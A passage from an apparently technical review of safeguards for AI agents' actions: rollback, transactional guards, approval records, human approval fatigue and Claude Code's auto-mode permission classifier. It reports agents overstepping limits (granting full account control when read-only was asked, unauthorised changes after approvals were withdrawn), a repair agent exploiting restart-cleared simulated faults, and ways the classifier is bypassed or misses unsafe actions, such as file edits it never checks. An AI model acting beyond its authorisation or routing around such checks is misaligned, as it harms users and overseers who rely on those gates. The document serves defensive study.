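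In a test that combined conflicts, faults and emails, 84% of runs with Atomix finished cleanly at the lower fault rate, compared with 67% without protection. Three older methods scored 79% to 82%, statistically tied with Atomix. Its advantage over them is convenience, because it avoided the waiting or rejected work that two of them caused and needs about 17 lines of code per tool, compared with about 50 for the third. The prototype runs in a single process, so a company with agents on many machines would have to build a distributed version first.

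### Trying, undoing and trying again

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, let an agent change a live system and then undo the changes if they don't help. Their agents repair cloud services. The system scores the severity of an outage by adding up alerts, broken service guarantees and unhealthy machines, each with a weight, and it handles a repair like this:

1. Record the current state and its severity.
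2. Run up to 20 commands. Where possible, the agent first does a dry run, which asks the cloud platform whether it would accept a command without carrying it out.
3. Save the previous state of each thing that a command changes.
4. Measure the severity again. If it hasn't risen, keep the repair. If it has, or if the service has crashed, restore the saved states in reverse order.

Stratus rejects any command it cannot undo, or replaces it with one it can undo. For instance, it moves a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it.

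Using GPT-4o, Stratus solved nine of 13 repair problems from the AIOpsLab benchmark when it undid failed attempts before retrying. It solved three when it retried without undoing them, and two when it had only one attempt. Failed repairs had left the service harder to fix. The sample is small, and GPT-4o is an old model. A stronger model might succeed more often on the first attempt and benefit less from undoing. On a second benchmark, ITBench, Stratus solved nine of 18 problems. In eight ITBench problems, it exploited the fact that the simulated faults disappeared after a restart, which might not work on a real fault.

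The paper guarantees that the severity never rises above its starting value in any "externally visible" state, but its definition of that term excludes every state during a repair. In one of its examples, an upgrade raises the severity from 15 to 22 before lowering it to 11, and people using the service are exposed to the rise. Cordon's shadow copy avoids this, but a copy of a folder can't show whether a repair will end an outage.

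The severity score also misses any harm it doesn't measure. Deleting paying customers' accounts, for example, might not set off an alert or make a machine unhealthy, so a gate like Stratus's could keep the deletion even though it was able to undo it.

Sun, Wang and Li (2026), in *Agentic Transaction*, apply the same approach to data analysis. Their agent works in small units, in each of which it explores the data, writes and runs some code, and validates the result. If validation fails, the system leaves the unit's changes out of the workspace and removes the attempt from the agent's memory, so the model doesn't continue from its own mistake.

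The validation uses a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, to estimate how likely the agent's code is with and without the evidence from the exploration. If the evidence barely makes the code more likely, the code probably isn't based on it, and the agent tries again. Errors and a language model's review can also trigger a retry.

When both used the model Qwen3.5, this agent scored 74.6% on the 104 tasks of KramaBench and Claude Code scored 64.0%. With GLM-5.2, the scores were closer, at 77.4% and 74.2%. The researchers tested the removal of failed attempts on the benchmark's environmental tasks, where the agent scored 90.0% with it and 78.3% without it. These scores measure the quality of the analysis. Sun and colleagues didn't test whether their validation stops harmful actions, and evidence in the data can support a query even if it leaks a customer's address.

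### When the agent needs the real reply

The main limit on holding effects back is that the runtime can't know what result a delayed action would have returned, and later steps may need that result. For example, an agent that has to book a hotel and then arrange a taxi needs to know which hotel accepted the booking. If the runtime holds the booking until the end of the task, the agent has no address to give the taxi company. Database transactions don't solve this problem. *Agent libOS* (2026), a runtime that keeps its own records in a database, leaves external actions outside its transactions because they can't take part in them.

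The simplest remedy is a simulated reply. When the agent sends an email, Atomix reports it as "queued" and the agent carries on. Atomix then reports the final outcome after the commit or abort. If it reported "sent" and later aborted, the agent might already have told the user that the email went out. Simulated replies work for most emails, since the agent rarely needs anything back. They don't work for the hotel, where a made-up address would send the taxi to the wrong place.

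A developer can also split the task into smaller transactions, so that the runtime commits one part and the agent starts the next with real replies. In the inactive accounts example, the first transaction could cover the search, the backup and the trial on a copy. After it commits, the backup system returns a real record, which the runtime can check before the second transaction deletes anything. Mohammadi and colleagues recommend transactions of about this size instead of a single transaction for an entire long workflow.

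But the more transactions a developer splits the task into, the less each check covers. If the agent reads the log in one transaction and posts to Slack in the next, the second check can catch the leak only if the runtime has kept a record of where the summary came from. The first transaction is also final by the time the runtime checks the second.

Compensation lets the agent get the real reply immediately. In Atomix's travel example, the runtime books the hotel, the flight and the car, and holds only the confirmation email. If the flight booking fails, it cancels the others, perhaps for a fee. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) considers compensation weaker than prevention for irreversible payments, messages, disclosures and physical actions. Compensation can still limit the damage from some of these. For example, a company can cancel an API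 key that was leaked to its on-call team, even though the team has already seen it.

Someone also has to specify the compensating action. *Robust Agent Compensation* criticises an earlier system, SagaLLM, for leaving this to a language model, which can choose the wrong action or inputs. When no reliable compensation exists, *Stop Means Stop* (2026) recommends a simpler gate that holds the call and removes duplicates.

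The best solution is a service that returns a real result without making the action final. For example, an airline that holds a seat for a day returns an actual price and booking number, which the agent can use in its planning. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) describes a runtime that uses such features where they exist, including database transactions and services that let a program save a draft before publishing it. The runtime compares the prepared result with what the user approved and discards the result if they differ. If a service has no such feature, the runtime can only control the request and check the outcome afterwards.

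The production database in the accounts example probably does have this feature. The runtime can open a database transaction, run the deletion, count the accounts actually deleted, and only then commit or cancel. In *Beyond Approved Actions*, the runtime locks the relevant tables throughout so that the data can't change between the check and the commit. If the check includes an hour's wait for a manager, other programs may be unable to update those tables during that time.

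### When the release itself fails

Even after a gate has approved everything, the runtime can lose the reply to an action it has released. If the connection drops during a payment, for example, the bank may have already made the payment or may never have received the request. Retrying could then result in a second payment, while giving up could leave the payment unmade.

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested agents using two small Llama models on 12 workflows. The agents completed 83.5% of runs when nothing went wrong. When an action succeeded but its reply was lost, they recovered in only 46.7% of the cases they could otherwise complete. Simply retrying the action duplicated its effect in 53.3% of runs. The researchers found a similar gap with larger commercial models.

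The usual protection against duplicates is an idempotency key, a label that the runtime attaches to a request so that a server receiving it twice carries out the request only once. For wire transfers, the keys raised the recovery rate from 65% to 100%. But only three of the 12 services in the test recognised such keys, and retries still caused duplicates on six of the others. Cordon attaches a key to every entry in its outbox. After a crash, it resends an action that may already have gone out only if it has evidence that a repeat is safe.

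When a task has two irreversible actions, the runtime has to release one before the other. If the second fails permanently, the task is left half done, and Mohammadi and colleagues argue that no runtime can prevent this unless the services themselves support a shared commit. The developer can still choose the order. For the inactive accounts, the deletion should go first, because the runtime can resend an email that fails. If the emails went first and the deletion failed, customers could be told about a deletion that never happened.

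## Keeping a condition true until the action runs

At nine in the morning, the agent finds forty inactive accounts, backs them up and sends the deletion to a manager for approval. At eleven, one of the forty customers logs in and places an order. The manager approves the list at two, and the runtime releases the deletion, which removes that customer's account even though it is no longer inactive. The search was correct when it ran, the backup came before the deletion, and the agent deleted exactly what the manager approved. Restoring the account from the backup won't bring back the order, because the agent made the backup before the customer placed it.

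A time-of-check to time-of-use problem occurs when a program checks a condition, the condition changes, and the program acts as though it still held. Agents are more exposed to this than most software because a model has to read each result and write the next call, which lengthens the gap between check and action. Staging lengthens it further. Holding effects in an outbox, as Cordon and Atomix do, delays their release, and waiting for a person can add hours.

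Locking the accounts for that long would stop the customers from using them. *From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts* (Lyu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) adds that an agent may rely on several databases, documents and outside services, so keeping one database transaction open is neither practical nor sufficient.

Browser agents have the same problem. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) describes how the values on a page can change after the agent reads them, so a purchase that was within the user's budget when the agent checked the price may exceed it by the time the agent clicks to buy.

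### An early measurement

Lilienthal and Hong measured this exposure in August 2025, in *Mind the Gap* (not the 2026 paper of almost the same name). Of the 97 ordinary tasks in the AgentDojo benchmark, they kept the 66 that need at least two tool calls and read through the correct sequence of calls for each. In 56 of the 66, an early call reads something, such as a calendar, and a later call assumes that it hasn't changed.

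They tried three defences with an agent running on GPT-4o:

- A model rewrote the user's request to discourage the agent from checking first and acting later. The number of vulnerable plans fell from 55 to 53.
- A monitor watched for pairs of tools that GPT-4o had labelled as risky in combination. It caught 25% of the vulnerable sequences at best, and 14% when it had to judge the agent's own plans.
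- The runtime merged a risky pair of tools into one, so that the model no longer had to think between them.

With all three in place, the share of executed runs containing a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%, a drop of about three tasks out of 66. The average gap between the two calls fell from 1.77 seconds to 0.08. Merging the tools clearly helped the most, but it only works when the second call doesn't depend on the model's judgement of the first result. The study also counted opportunities for harm, which are more common than actual harm because a calendar, for example, usually doesn't change between two calls.

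Rashidi found that only two of the 39 works in a survey of execution security address this gap, and one of those is about browser agents. One of the four recurring root causes listed in the same survey is authorisation that a system checks once and then trusts forever.

### Three guards for one write

A standard way for databases to avoid long locks is optimistic concurrency control, which Kung and Robinson described in 1981. In a common form, each record has a version number that goes up with every change. A program reads the record and its version, then does its work without locking anything. The database then accepts the program's write only if the version hasn't changed. If it has, the program starts again.

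Starting again takes little work for an ordinary program, but an agent may need a new plan and another approval, so it matters whether the change was harmless. Lyu and colleagues give the example of an agent that proposes an £80 refund when its limit is £100. A version number rises if the customer changes her display name or the limit drops to £90, even though the refund is still fine. It also rises if the limit drops to £50 or a colleague issues the refund first, and in those cases the agent must not go ahead.

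*Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) compared three guards that treat such changes differently. In one example, an agent promotes a snapshot, making a saved copy of a dataset the official one. The agent has read that the snapshot passed validation, that nobody has promoted it yet, and that policy allows the promotion. The record is at version 17.

| Change before the write | Any-change guard | Version guard | Condition guard |
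|---|---|---|---|
| The snapshot fails validation (version 18) | Block | Block | Block |
| An audit field changes (version 18) | Block | Block | Allow |
| Another program logs a note elsewhere (still version 17) | Block | Allow | Allow |

The any-change guard blocks the write if anything in the system has changed since the read. The version guard blocks it if this record has changed. The condition guard ignores version numbers and tests the safety condition again as part of the write itself. For the deletion task, a condition guard would look roughly like this:

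```
delete from accounts
where id in (the forty account numbers)
  and last_login < one_year_ago
  and last_changed <= backup_time
```

The database checks the conditions in the last two lines and deletes the account in the same operation. The returning customer fails both checks, so her account stays. The last line also prevents deletion when the backup is out of date. The agent should then email only the customers whose accounts the database reports as deleted, because the original list is now wrong.

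### What the guards stopped

Zheng and colleagues tested sixteen operations, including restarting a failed job, deleting an unused file and disabling a former employee's account. They recorded 3,456 proposed actions from three small open models and ran the same proposals under every guard. The first version of the study used only a simulator. The revised version also ran the operations on PostgreSQL, a widely used database, and a separate program checked the database's log to determine whether each write was safe.

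In the strictest test, correct proposals written in advance replaced the models' own, and another program changed the data at the worst possible moment. Each method was tested against 1,600 harmful changes, 1,600 harmless ones and 320 trials with no change.

| Method | Unsafe writes, out of all 3,520 trials | Harmless changes blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 45.5% | 0% |
| Check, then write separately | 45.5% | 0% |
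| Any-change guard | 0% | 100% |
| Version guard | 0% | 80% |
| Condition guard | 0% | 0% |

The 45.5% is the 1,600 harmful changes as a share of all the trials, so a separate check stopped none of them. The 80% also comes from the experiment's design, because four in five of the harmless changes touched the agent's record. A company whose records rarely change would get far fewer false blocks from a version guard.

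A second test was closer to ordinary use. Other programs made changes at random times, and each agent waited up to 0.3 seconds between reading and writing. With sixteen such programs making mostly harmful changes, 66.0% of unguarded writes were unsafe. But with a separate check just before the write, at most 0.2% were unsafe in any configuration. The check and the write were less than a millisecond apart, so a change rarely happened between them.

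Checking again just before the action removes nearly all of the risk from accidental changes. Putting the check inside the write removes the rest, which matters when the action is irreversible or an attacker can choose when the change happens. This adds almost no time, since the median for every guard was under a millisecond.

The choice of guard matters more on a busy system. When 70% of the random changes were harmless, agents safely completed 77.8% of attempts with the condition guard, 33.5% with the version guard and 3.5% with the any-change guard.

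### What the condition leaves out

Zheng and colleagues also tested five hazards that their conditions didn't mention, such as a newer snapshot that somebody had already promoted. The condition guard let all five through in every trial. The version guard stopped three, because they changed the record the agent had read. It missed the other two, a used-up quota and a new reference to a file the agent was deleting, because both were stored in other tables.

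A version guard thus gives some protection against conditions that the developer forgot, but it also causes false blocks. For a harmless and reversible write, the condition guard is the better choice. For the customer accounts, a developer could reasonably use both and accept that some deletions will need to be checked again.

Lyu and colleagues propose a compromise between the two, a system called ATR. It records which facts a pending action depends on and rechecks only the conditions that a change affects. It then keeps the action, updates a detail such as a display name, requests a new plan, or blocks the action. If an input changes and has no precise test, ATR treats the change as relevant. In their tests, a guard that rejected every version change sent all the harmless cases back for replanning, while ATR sent none back and still stopped every harmful one. However, the 210,000 test runs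 repeat only 15 cases, and the researchers wrote both the conditions and the correct answers.

ATR also depends on a complete record of what the action relied on. When the researchers deleted the link between the deciding fact and the action in 1%, 5% and 10% of cases, harmful actions got through in 0.95%, 5.05% and 9.97% of cases.

Conditions that involve a second table need extra care. Zheng and colleagues tried to repair the case of the file with a new reference:

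1. They added a line to the deletion that looks for references in the other table. This stopped the deletion whenever the reference was already saved. But when another program was still saving the reference as the deletion began, the deletion went through in all 100 trials, because the database could look up the references as they stood before the save.
2. They made both programs lock the file's record first. The deletion then waited for the other program to finish, found the reference, and stopped in all 100 trials. The median deletion took about 0.2 milliseconds longer.

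The second repair works only if every program that can add a reference uses the lock. In the accounts example, a customer might open a support ticket asking the company to keep her account. The company can change the ticket program to lock the account if the tickets are in the same database, but probably not if another company runs the ticket system.

### Who supplies the version number

A version guard requires the version number of the record the agent read. Either the model can include this number in its tool call, or the runtime can record it at the time of the read. Zheng and colleagues tested both designs on the recorded proposals and found unsafe writes in 4.9% of decisions when the model supplied the number, and none when the runtime recorded it.

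The failures came from models that copied the version number incorrectly. Suppose the snapshot is at version 17 but the model writes 18. The snapshot then fails validation, which moves its record to version 18. The two numbers now match, so the database promotes the bad snapshot.

All of the 4.9% came from one of the three models, Phi-4-mini, which wrote the wrong number in 43.7% of its proposals. The other two had no unsafe writes on those proposals. In later runs with larger models, Gemma4-31B had unsafe writes in 0.1% of decisions and Qwen3.5-27B in 1.1%. The runtime handled the read and already has the number, so there is no reason to ask a model to copy it, even though a frontier model would probably do so correctly nearly every time.

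### Telling the agent about the change

An agent might stop on its own, without a guard, if it learns that a condition has changed. Santos-Grueiro (2026) tested this in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* with five models on office and software tasks. The prompt allowed a change only while its approval and the conditions behind that approval still held. Partway through, the owner withdrew the approval or changed one of the conditions. Depending on the run, the agent received no signal, a notice of what had happened, or a tool for checking the current status. The table shows how many runs ended in an unauthorised change.

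| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |

Fable's totals are smaller because Anthropic's service refused some of the requests as possible cyber misuse.

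The first column makes the models look slightly worse than they should, because they couldn't see many of the changes. But 14 of the 36 changes would have shown up if the agent had checked again with its ordinary tools, and GPT-5.6 Sol still made an unauthorised change in eight of those 14 cases and Sonnet in nine. The status tool helped most where the agent used it most. GPT called it after the change in 34 of its 36 runs, while Sonnet called it in only 12 and improved much less.

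The notice worked very well for the three strongest models. But the runtime must detect the change to send a notice, and once it has, it can also block the write. A notice is still useful because it can spare the agent a pointless attempt.

An agent also has to understand why its action was blocked, or it may try again. Zheng and colleagues blocked proposals that had become unsafe and varied the explanation. Small models tried to repeat the write after 48.2% of blocks when they were told only that the version had changed and were given a possibly outdated copy of the record. The rate was 26.6% when they were given the current record instead, 5.2% when the message also explained that a precondition had failed, and 1.6% when it named the failed condition and the value found.

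### When the condition is somebody's approval

An approval can expire, or its owner can withdraw it, while the data stays the same. Santos-Grueiro gives the example of an agent that prepares a software release whose only approval is then revoked. The files and the target haven't changed, so a version guard lets the release through. In a coding test with GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable and Sonnet, a publishing service that checked only the state of the code released all twelve fixes whose approval the owner had secretly withdrawn. A service that also checked the approval as part of the release published none.

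Approvals and data are often in different systems, so an approval can change between the check and the write. Zheng and colleagues asked a separate service for permission just before a guarded write. When they forced a revocation between the two steps, 9.1% of all writes were unsafe. Lyu and colleagues found the same problem with a refund policy stored apart from the order. When the policy changed after the check, a write that compared only the order's version succeeded in all 100 repeats, while one that also compared the policy's version failed in all 100.

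Even a current approval protects little if it's vague. Santos-Grueiro reviewed seventeen security flaws, since fixed, in three agent products. In five, an approval remained valid after the facts behind it had changed. In the other twelve, the facts hadn't changed, but the approval didn't cover what the agent ran. In *Approval Laundering*, a working draft on one coding agent, Wang (2026) also found that the executed action can differ from the approved one, and that a precise approval record prevents only some of these differences.

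The remedy is to bind the approval to one exact action, which takes more than the scope and expiry time of Leong's tokens. Wang's record covers the person, the agent, the session, the tool, the arguments, the scope and the expiry time, and Santos-Grueiro adds the version of the data and a number that works only once. For the deletion, the manager's approval might contain these fields:

| Field | Value | What it prevents |
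|---|---|---|
| Tool and arguments | Delete these forty accounts in production | Deleting a forty-first account |
| Agent and session | This agent, in this run | Another agent or a later run using the approval |
| Data version | The accounts as the manager saw them | Deleting an account that has changed since |
| Expiry | 30 minutes after approval | Acting on a decision from last week |
| One-time number | Used up by the deletion | Running the deletion twice |

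The runtime has to check the fields of each approval together. Suppose the manager approves Monday's list, then approves a new list on Tuesday and withdraws that second approval. If a gate separately checks whether any approval is still valid and whether any approval matches the current list, both checks pass, because Monday's approval is still valid and Tuesday's matches the list. But no valid approval covers the current list.

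Agent frameworks differ in what they recheck when an approved call runs. According to Santos-Grueiro, LangChain's approval feature and the OpenHands toolkit run the call without rereading the approval or the outside data. OpenAI's Agents SDK looks up the decision when the call runs and ties that decision to the call's identifier and a fingerprint of its arguments.

If the approval service and the database are separate, Santos-Grueiro proposes a reservation. The approval service checks that the approval is still valid and issues a single-use permit for the exact action, and the database uses up the permit in the same step as the write. The database then doesn't have to contact the approval service during the write, but a manager can't recall a permit once it has been issued. With a ten-minute permit, and clocks that are each within a second of the correct time, the deletion could happen as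 late as ten minutes and two seconds after the service issued the permit.

A shorter-lived permit reduces that risk, but it may expire before the deletion starts if the database is busy or the agent is slow, and the agent will then have to request another. If a withdrawal has to take effect immediately, the two systems must coordinate at the moment of the write, or the approval service must be able to cancel permits it has issued.

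## Who or what decides that a gate may open

An exact approval record shows that a manager approved deleting forty specific accounts, but it doesn't show that she read the list. She may have clicked "approve" because the last hundred requests were harmless.

A developer can leave the decision to a fixed rule, to a person who answers each request, to a person who approves the plan, or to a classifier, here a language model that reads a proposed action and answers "allow" or "block". Each can judge different conditions. For the deletion, they compare like this:

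| Decider | Can judge | Can't judge |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | Whether the backup covers all forty accounts | Whether "clean up the old accounts" meant these forty |
| Person, asked about each action | Whether she wants this deletion, if the request shows what it will delete | What a script will do, if the request shows only the command |
| Person, asked about the plan | Whether deletion is the right approach | Which accounts the search will return |
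| Classifier | Whether the deletion fits the user's request, even if nobody wrote a rule for it | Facts it doesn't receive, such as who owns an account |

### What people approve

In manual mode, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks the user for approval before running most commands. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests. Careful users would do the same if 97% of the requests were harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness.

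People who are asked to approve every action often let a fixed and very loose rule decide instead. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval. Many of these rules allow any Python or Node command, which is nearly the same as allowing everything, since a script can delete files too. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks switched off.

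People pay less attention to each approval request as the requests pile up, which is usually called approval fatigue. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) points to the same effect in earlier research on security warnings. But some requests give too little information for even an attentive user to judge them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) traces 105 of 290 reported problems partly to user review. In 80 cases the user had let actions through automatically, and in 31 the request was uninformative. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it runs whatever the script contains.

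Developers who carefully review an agent's code don't necessarily check its actions closely before approving them. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices did this more often than others. Heavy users may both hear of more incidents and approve more, but a survey can't establish whether that explains the link. The sample was also self-selected, and respondents reported their behavior from memory.

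### One dangerous command among the routine ones

To measure whether people catch dangerous permission requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were in an evaluation but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, one permission request displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The vendor recorded each tester's answer, and the dangerous command never ran. Anthropic then gave the same dangerous commands to its classifier.

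The testers blocked 13.6% of the commands and the classifier blocked 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, so the rest of this table follows by subtraction.

| | Tester blocked | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

A gate that required approval from both the person and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%), about half a percentage point more than the classifier alone.

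Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate didn't change. This looks like approval fatigue, although the testers who got through 50 requests may also have been the ones who clicked fastest. Fatigue within the session can't be the whole explanation, because testers who had barely started still approved about five out of six dangerous commands.

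The testers had little reason to care, since the project wasn't theirs and they had no data to lose. A developer asked to wipe her own database would probably check more carefully. Also, Anthropic, which sells the product, ran the comparison and decided what counted as clearly dangerous. I would not treat 13.6% as the rate for real engineers at work, but their rate would have to be more than six times higher to match the classifier's.

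The commands in this comparison were all dangerous, like Cordon's 45 workflows, so the comparison can't show how often the classifier wrongly blocks safe commands. Commenting on the study in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, software developer Willison (2026) accepts that constant approval requests don't produce safe behaviour. But he points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got past the classifier and asks for more independent confirmation.

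### Asking about the plan instead

Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of single actions. Plans come up less often than single actions and give the user more to judge. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most approval requests in deployed products show only a raw command on one line, while plans and previews of file changes give the user the most information.

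A user may reject a plan because she prefers a different design, and Anthropic doesn't report how many of the rejected plans would have done harm. The 39% figure shows that people engage with plans, but it doesn't show that they find the faults in them.

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this more directly. In the study, 248 people used an assistant running on GPT-3.5-turbo for six simulated everyday tasks, such as exchanging currency and booking flights. Half could edit the assistant's plan before it started. Independently of that, half could check each action and approve it, comment on it or replace it. The table shows how often three of the tasks ended correctly, and the average for all six.

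| Task | No involvement | Actions only | Plan only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two currency trades (flawed plan) | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Setting alarms (correct plan) | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Trip to Japan (correct plan, poor execution) | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| All six tasks | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

In the currency task, the plan put both trades into one step, but the assistant could carry out only one action per step, so it skipped a trade. Only people who could edit the plan could fix this, and few did. In the alarm task, the plan was already right and people made it worse. In the travel task, the assistant often picked an itinerary that didn't match the request, an error nobody could have found in the plan. The differences between the overall averages weren't statistically significant.

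Participants also had to say whether they trusted each plan. In the two groups that couldn't edit plans, participants distrusted the three flawed plans 13% of the time on average, the same rate as for the three correct plans, so they apparently couldn't tell flawed plans from correct ones. Some of the flaws were minor, and the assistant usually completed one of the three flawed plans correctly. But the currency plan failed every time in these groups, and at least 80% of participants trusted it.

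He and colleagues conclude that involving people in execution helps more consistently than involving them in planning, and that both add mental effort. Their experiment used GPT-3.5-turbo, a very old model, and the mistakes in a current model's plans are probably rarer and harder to spot. None of the six tasks contained a dangerous action. Neither their experiment nor Anthropic's had people look for the same danger in a plan and in a single action, so it remains unclear whether people judge better when asked to approve a plan or a single action.

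### How Claude Code's classifier decides

In auto mode, a classifier answers the permission requests in the user's place. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions in the terminal now start in this mode by default. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the original design:

1. The runtime allows tools that can't change anything, such as file searches.
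2. It also allows edits to files inside the project folder, because the user can review them later through version control.
3. For everything else, including shell commands, the classifier gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt.
4. If the quick answer is to block, the classifier considers the same material again, this time reasoning step by step, and makes the final decision.

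The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The runtime removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, and it removes the tool results so that planted text can't reach the classifier. More than twenty rules describe what to block, such as deleting cloud storage in bulk or disabling logs. The classifier then looks for exceptions and for evidence that the user asked for the action. It treats anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorised.

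A classifier can catch problems that would be hard to put into code. In one case at Anthropic, an employee asked for read-only access to billing data, and Claude tried to assign a role with full control of the cloud account. The role and the command were both valid, but they didn't match the request.

The full process blocks fewer harmless actions than the quick pass alone, but it misses more actions that should be blocked. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees, the quick pass alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, while the full process blocked 0.4%. On 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond its instructions, the quick pass missed 6.6% and the full process missed 17%. With only 52 cases, the full process's true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. A company could reserve the stricter quick pass for irreversible actions, where false blocks matter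 less.

*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) found a similar trade-off between two models that choose an agent's permissions for a task. RoBERTa-large, a small model trained for the job, withheld at least one necessary permission in 21% of tasks. Claude Haiku did so in 11%, but it granted more unnecessary permissions.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but accepted something that resembled approval without checking whether it covered the action. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't agreed to overwrite the history of the repository.

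Since the summer of 2026, auto mode has treated sending code or secrets to an outside destination as a "hard deny", which the classifier should never approve, even if the user consents. A user who still wants to send them has to leave auto mode or run the command herself. An organisation can add other actions to the category. But a model still determines whether an action belongs there, so a hard deny is less reliable than a rule in code.

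When the classifier blocks an action, Claude receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If there is no user to ask, the run ends. This limit stops an agent that keeps attempting actions the classifier blocks, but an agent whose harmful actions all pass will never trigger it.

### Flagged sessions and hired attackers

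Anthropic also studied real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to such use of their data. A model graded each session for how severe the harm was and how clearly the user had asked for it. Harm as severe as deleting rows from a production database, without an explicit request, occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. The rate was also higher in manual sessions at every other level of severity that Anthropic tested.

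The comparison is consistent with auto mode being safer, but it can't establish that. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. If people keep manual approval for production systems, their sessions will contain more serious harm even when both gates work equally well. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. If a session can be flagged because the classifier blocked an attempt, the auto mode group will include more sessions in which nothing bad happened, which would lower its percentage.

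The red-teaming is stronger evidence about whether the classifier copes with attacks its developers haven't seen. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. It gave Anthropic some of the successful attacks and kept others back. Anthropic then improved the classifier, mainly by giving it more facts about its surroundings, such as whether a repository is public or contains unsaved work.

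On the attacks that Apollo had kept back, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Across these attacks and the ones Anthropic had used to make the improvements, the share missed fell from 12% to 7%, so the rate on new attacks alone may be slightly higher than 7%. Anthropic does not report how many more harmless actions the new version blocks, and this account of Apollo's work comes from Anthropic.

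A second company, Trajectory Labs, tried 72 prompt injections ten times each against several models. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But even with all permission checks off, only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, so the classifier had almost no successful attacks to prevent. The results for GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex are better evidence of a gate's value, because an automatic reviewer reduced the rate of successful attacks from 19.03% to 5.83%.

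### When the request is ambiguous

An independent test in April 2026, reported in *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), produced very different results. Its benchmark, AmPermBench, has 128 requests in which the user's aim is clear but the scope may not be. The agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in auto mode, had to delete old code branches, cancel jobs on a computing cluster, restart services or delete stored files. A typical request was to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" on a cluster that also held other people's jobs with similar names. An action counted as unsafe if it affected anything outside the user's ticket or environment, or anything the user did not own.

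The agent attempted 142 unsafe actions, and auto mode let 115 of them through, or 81.0%. It also blocked 22 of 111 safe ones.

Part of the 81.0% comes from actions the classifier never checked. Agents often couldn't find the usual command for a task, so they edited the file that listed the jobs or stored objects. Auto mode allows edits inside the project folder without consulting the classifier, and 51 of the unsafe actions got through this way. The benchmark's simulated services kept their state in those files, which inflates the figure, since editing a local list on a real cluster usually wouldn't cancel anyone's job. The gap still exists in projects whose files control live infrastructure.

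Of the actions the classifier evaluated, it missed 64 of 91 unsafe ones (70.3%) and blocked 22 of 69 safe ones. The following table compares these results with Anthropic's figures.

| Test | Harmful actions in the test | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, original design | 52 real actions that an employee refused or someone flagged later | 17% |
| AmPermBench, classifier only | 91 actions on targets outside an often vague request | 70.3% |
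| AmPermBench, with file edits | The same 91 and 51 unchecked edits | 81.0% |
| Anthropic's study with testers | 1,053 showings of a clearly dangerous command | 11% |
| Apollo, after improvements | Synthetic attacks on coding work | 7% |

The tests differ in what the classifier has to recognize. A command that wipes a database looks dangerous, but cancelling job 4819 instead of job 4812 looks harmless unless one knows who owns job 4819. That information is usually in a tool result, which the runtime doesn't show the classifier. The definitions of an unsafe action also differ, since AmPermBench includes cancelling the wrong job in a development queue, while Anthropic's 52 cases include only actions that somebody had noticed and objected to. Ji and colleagues also tested the April 2026 version, which predates the improvements that followed Apollo's attacks. Those improvements might help with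 code branches, but information about whether a repository is public doesn't show who owns a job.

Ji and colleagues warn against comparing their rates directly with Anthropic's 17%. Their test used one agent model, ran each request once, and relied on Claude Opus to label the actions, although a human checker agreed with 44 of 50 labels. Still, the test exposes a weakness in the classifier. Anthropic's list of actions that auto mode should block includes canceling the job with the closest name when a user says "cancel my job". In almost the same situation in AmPermBench, 17 of 32 unsafe cancellations got through.

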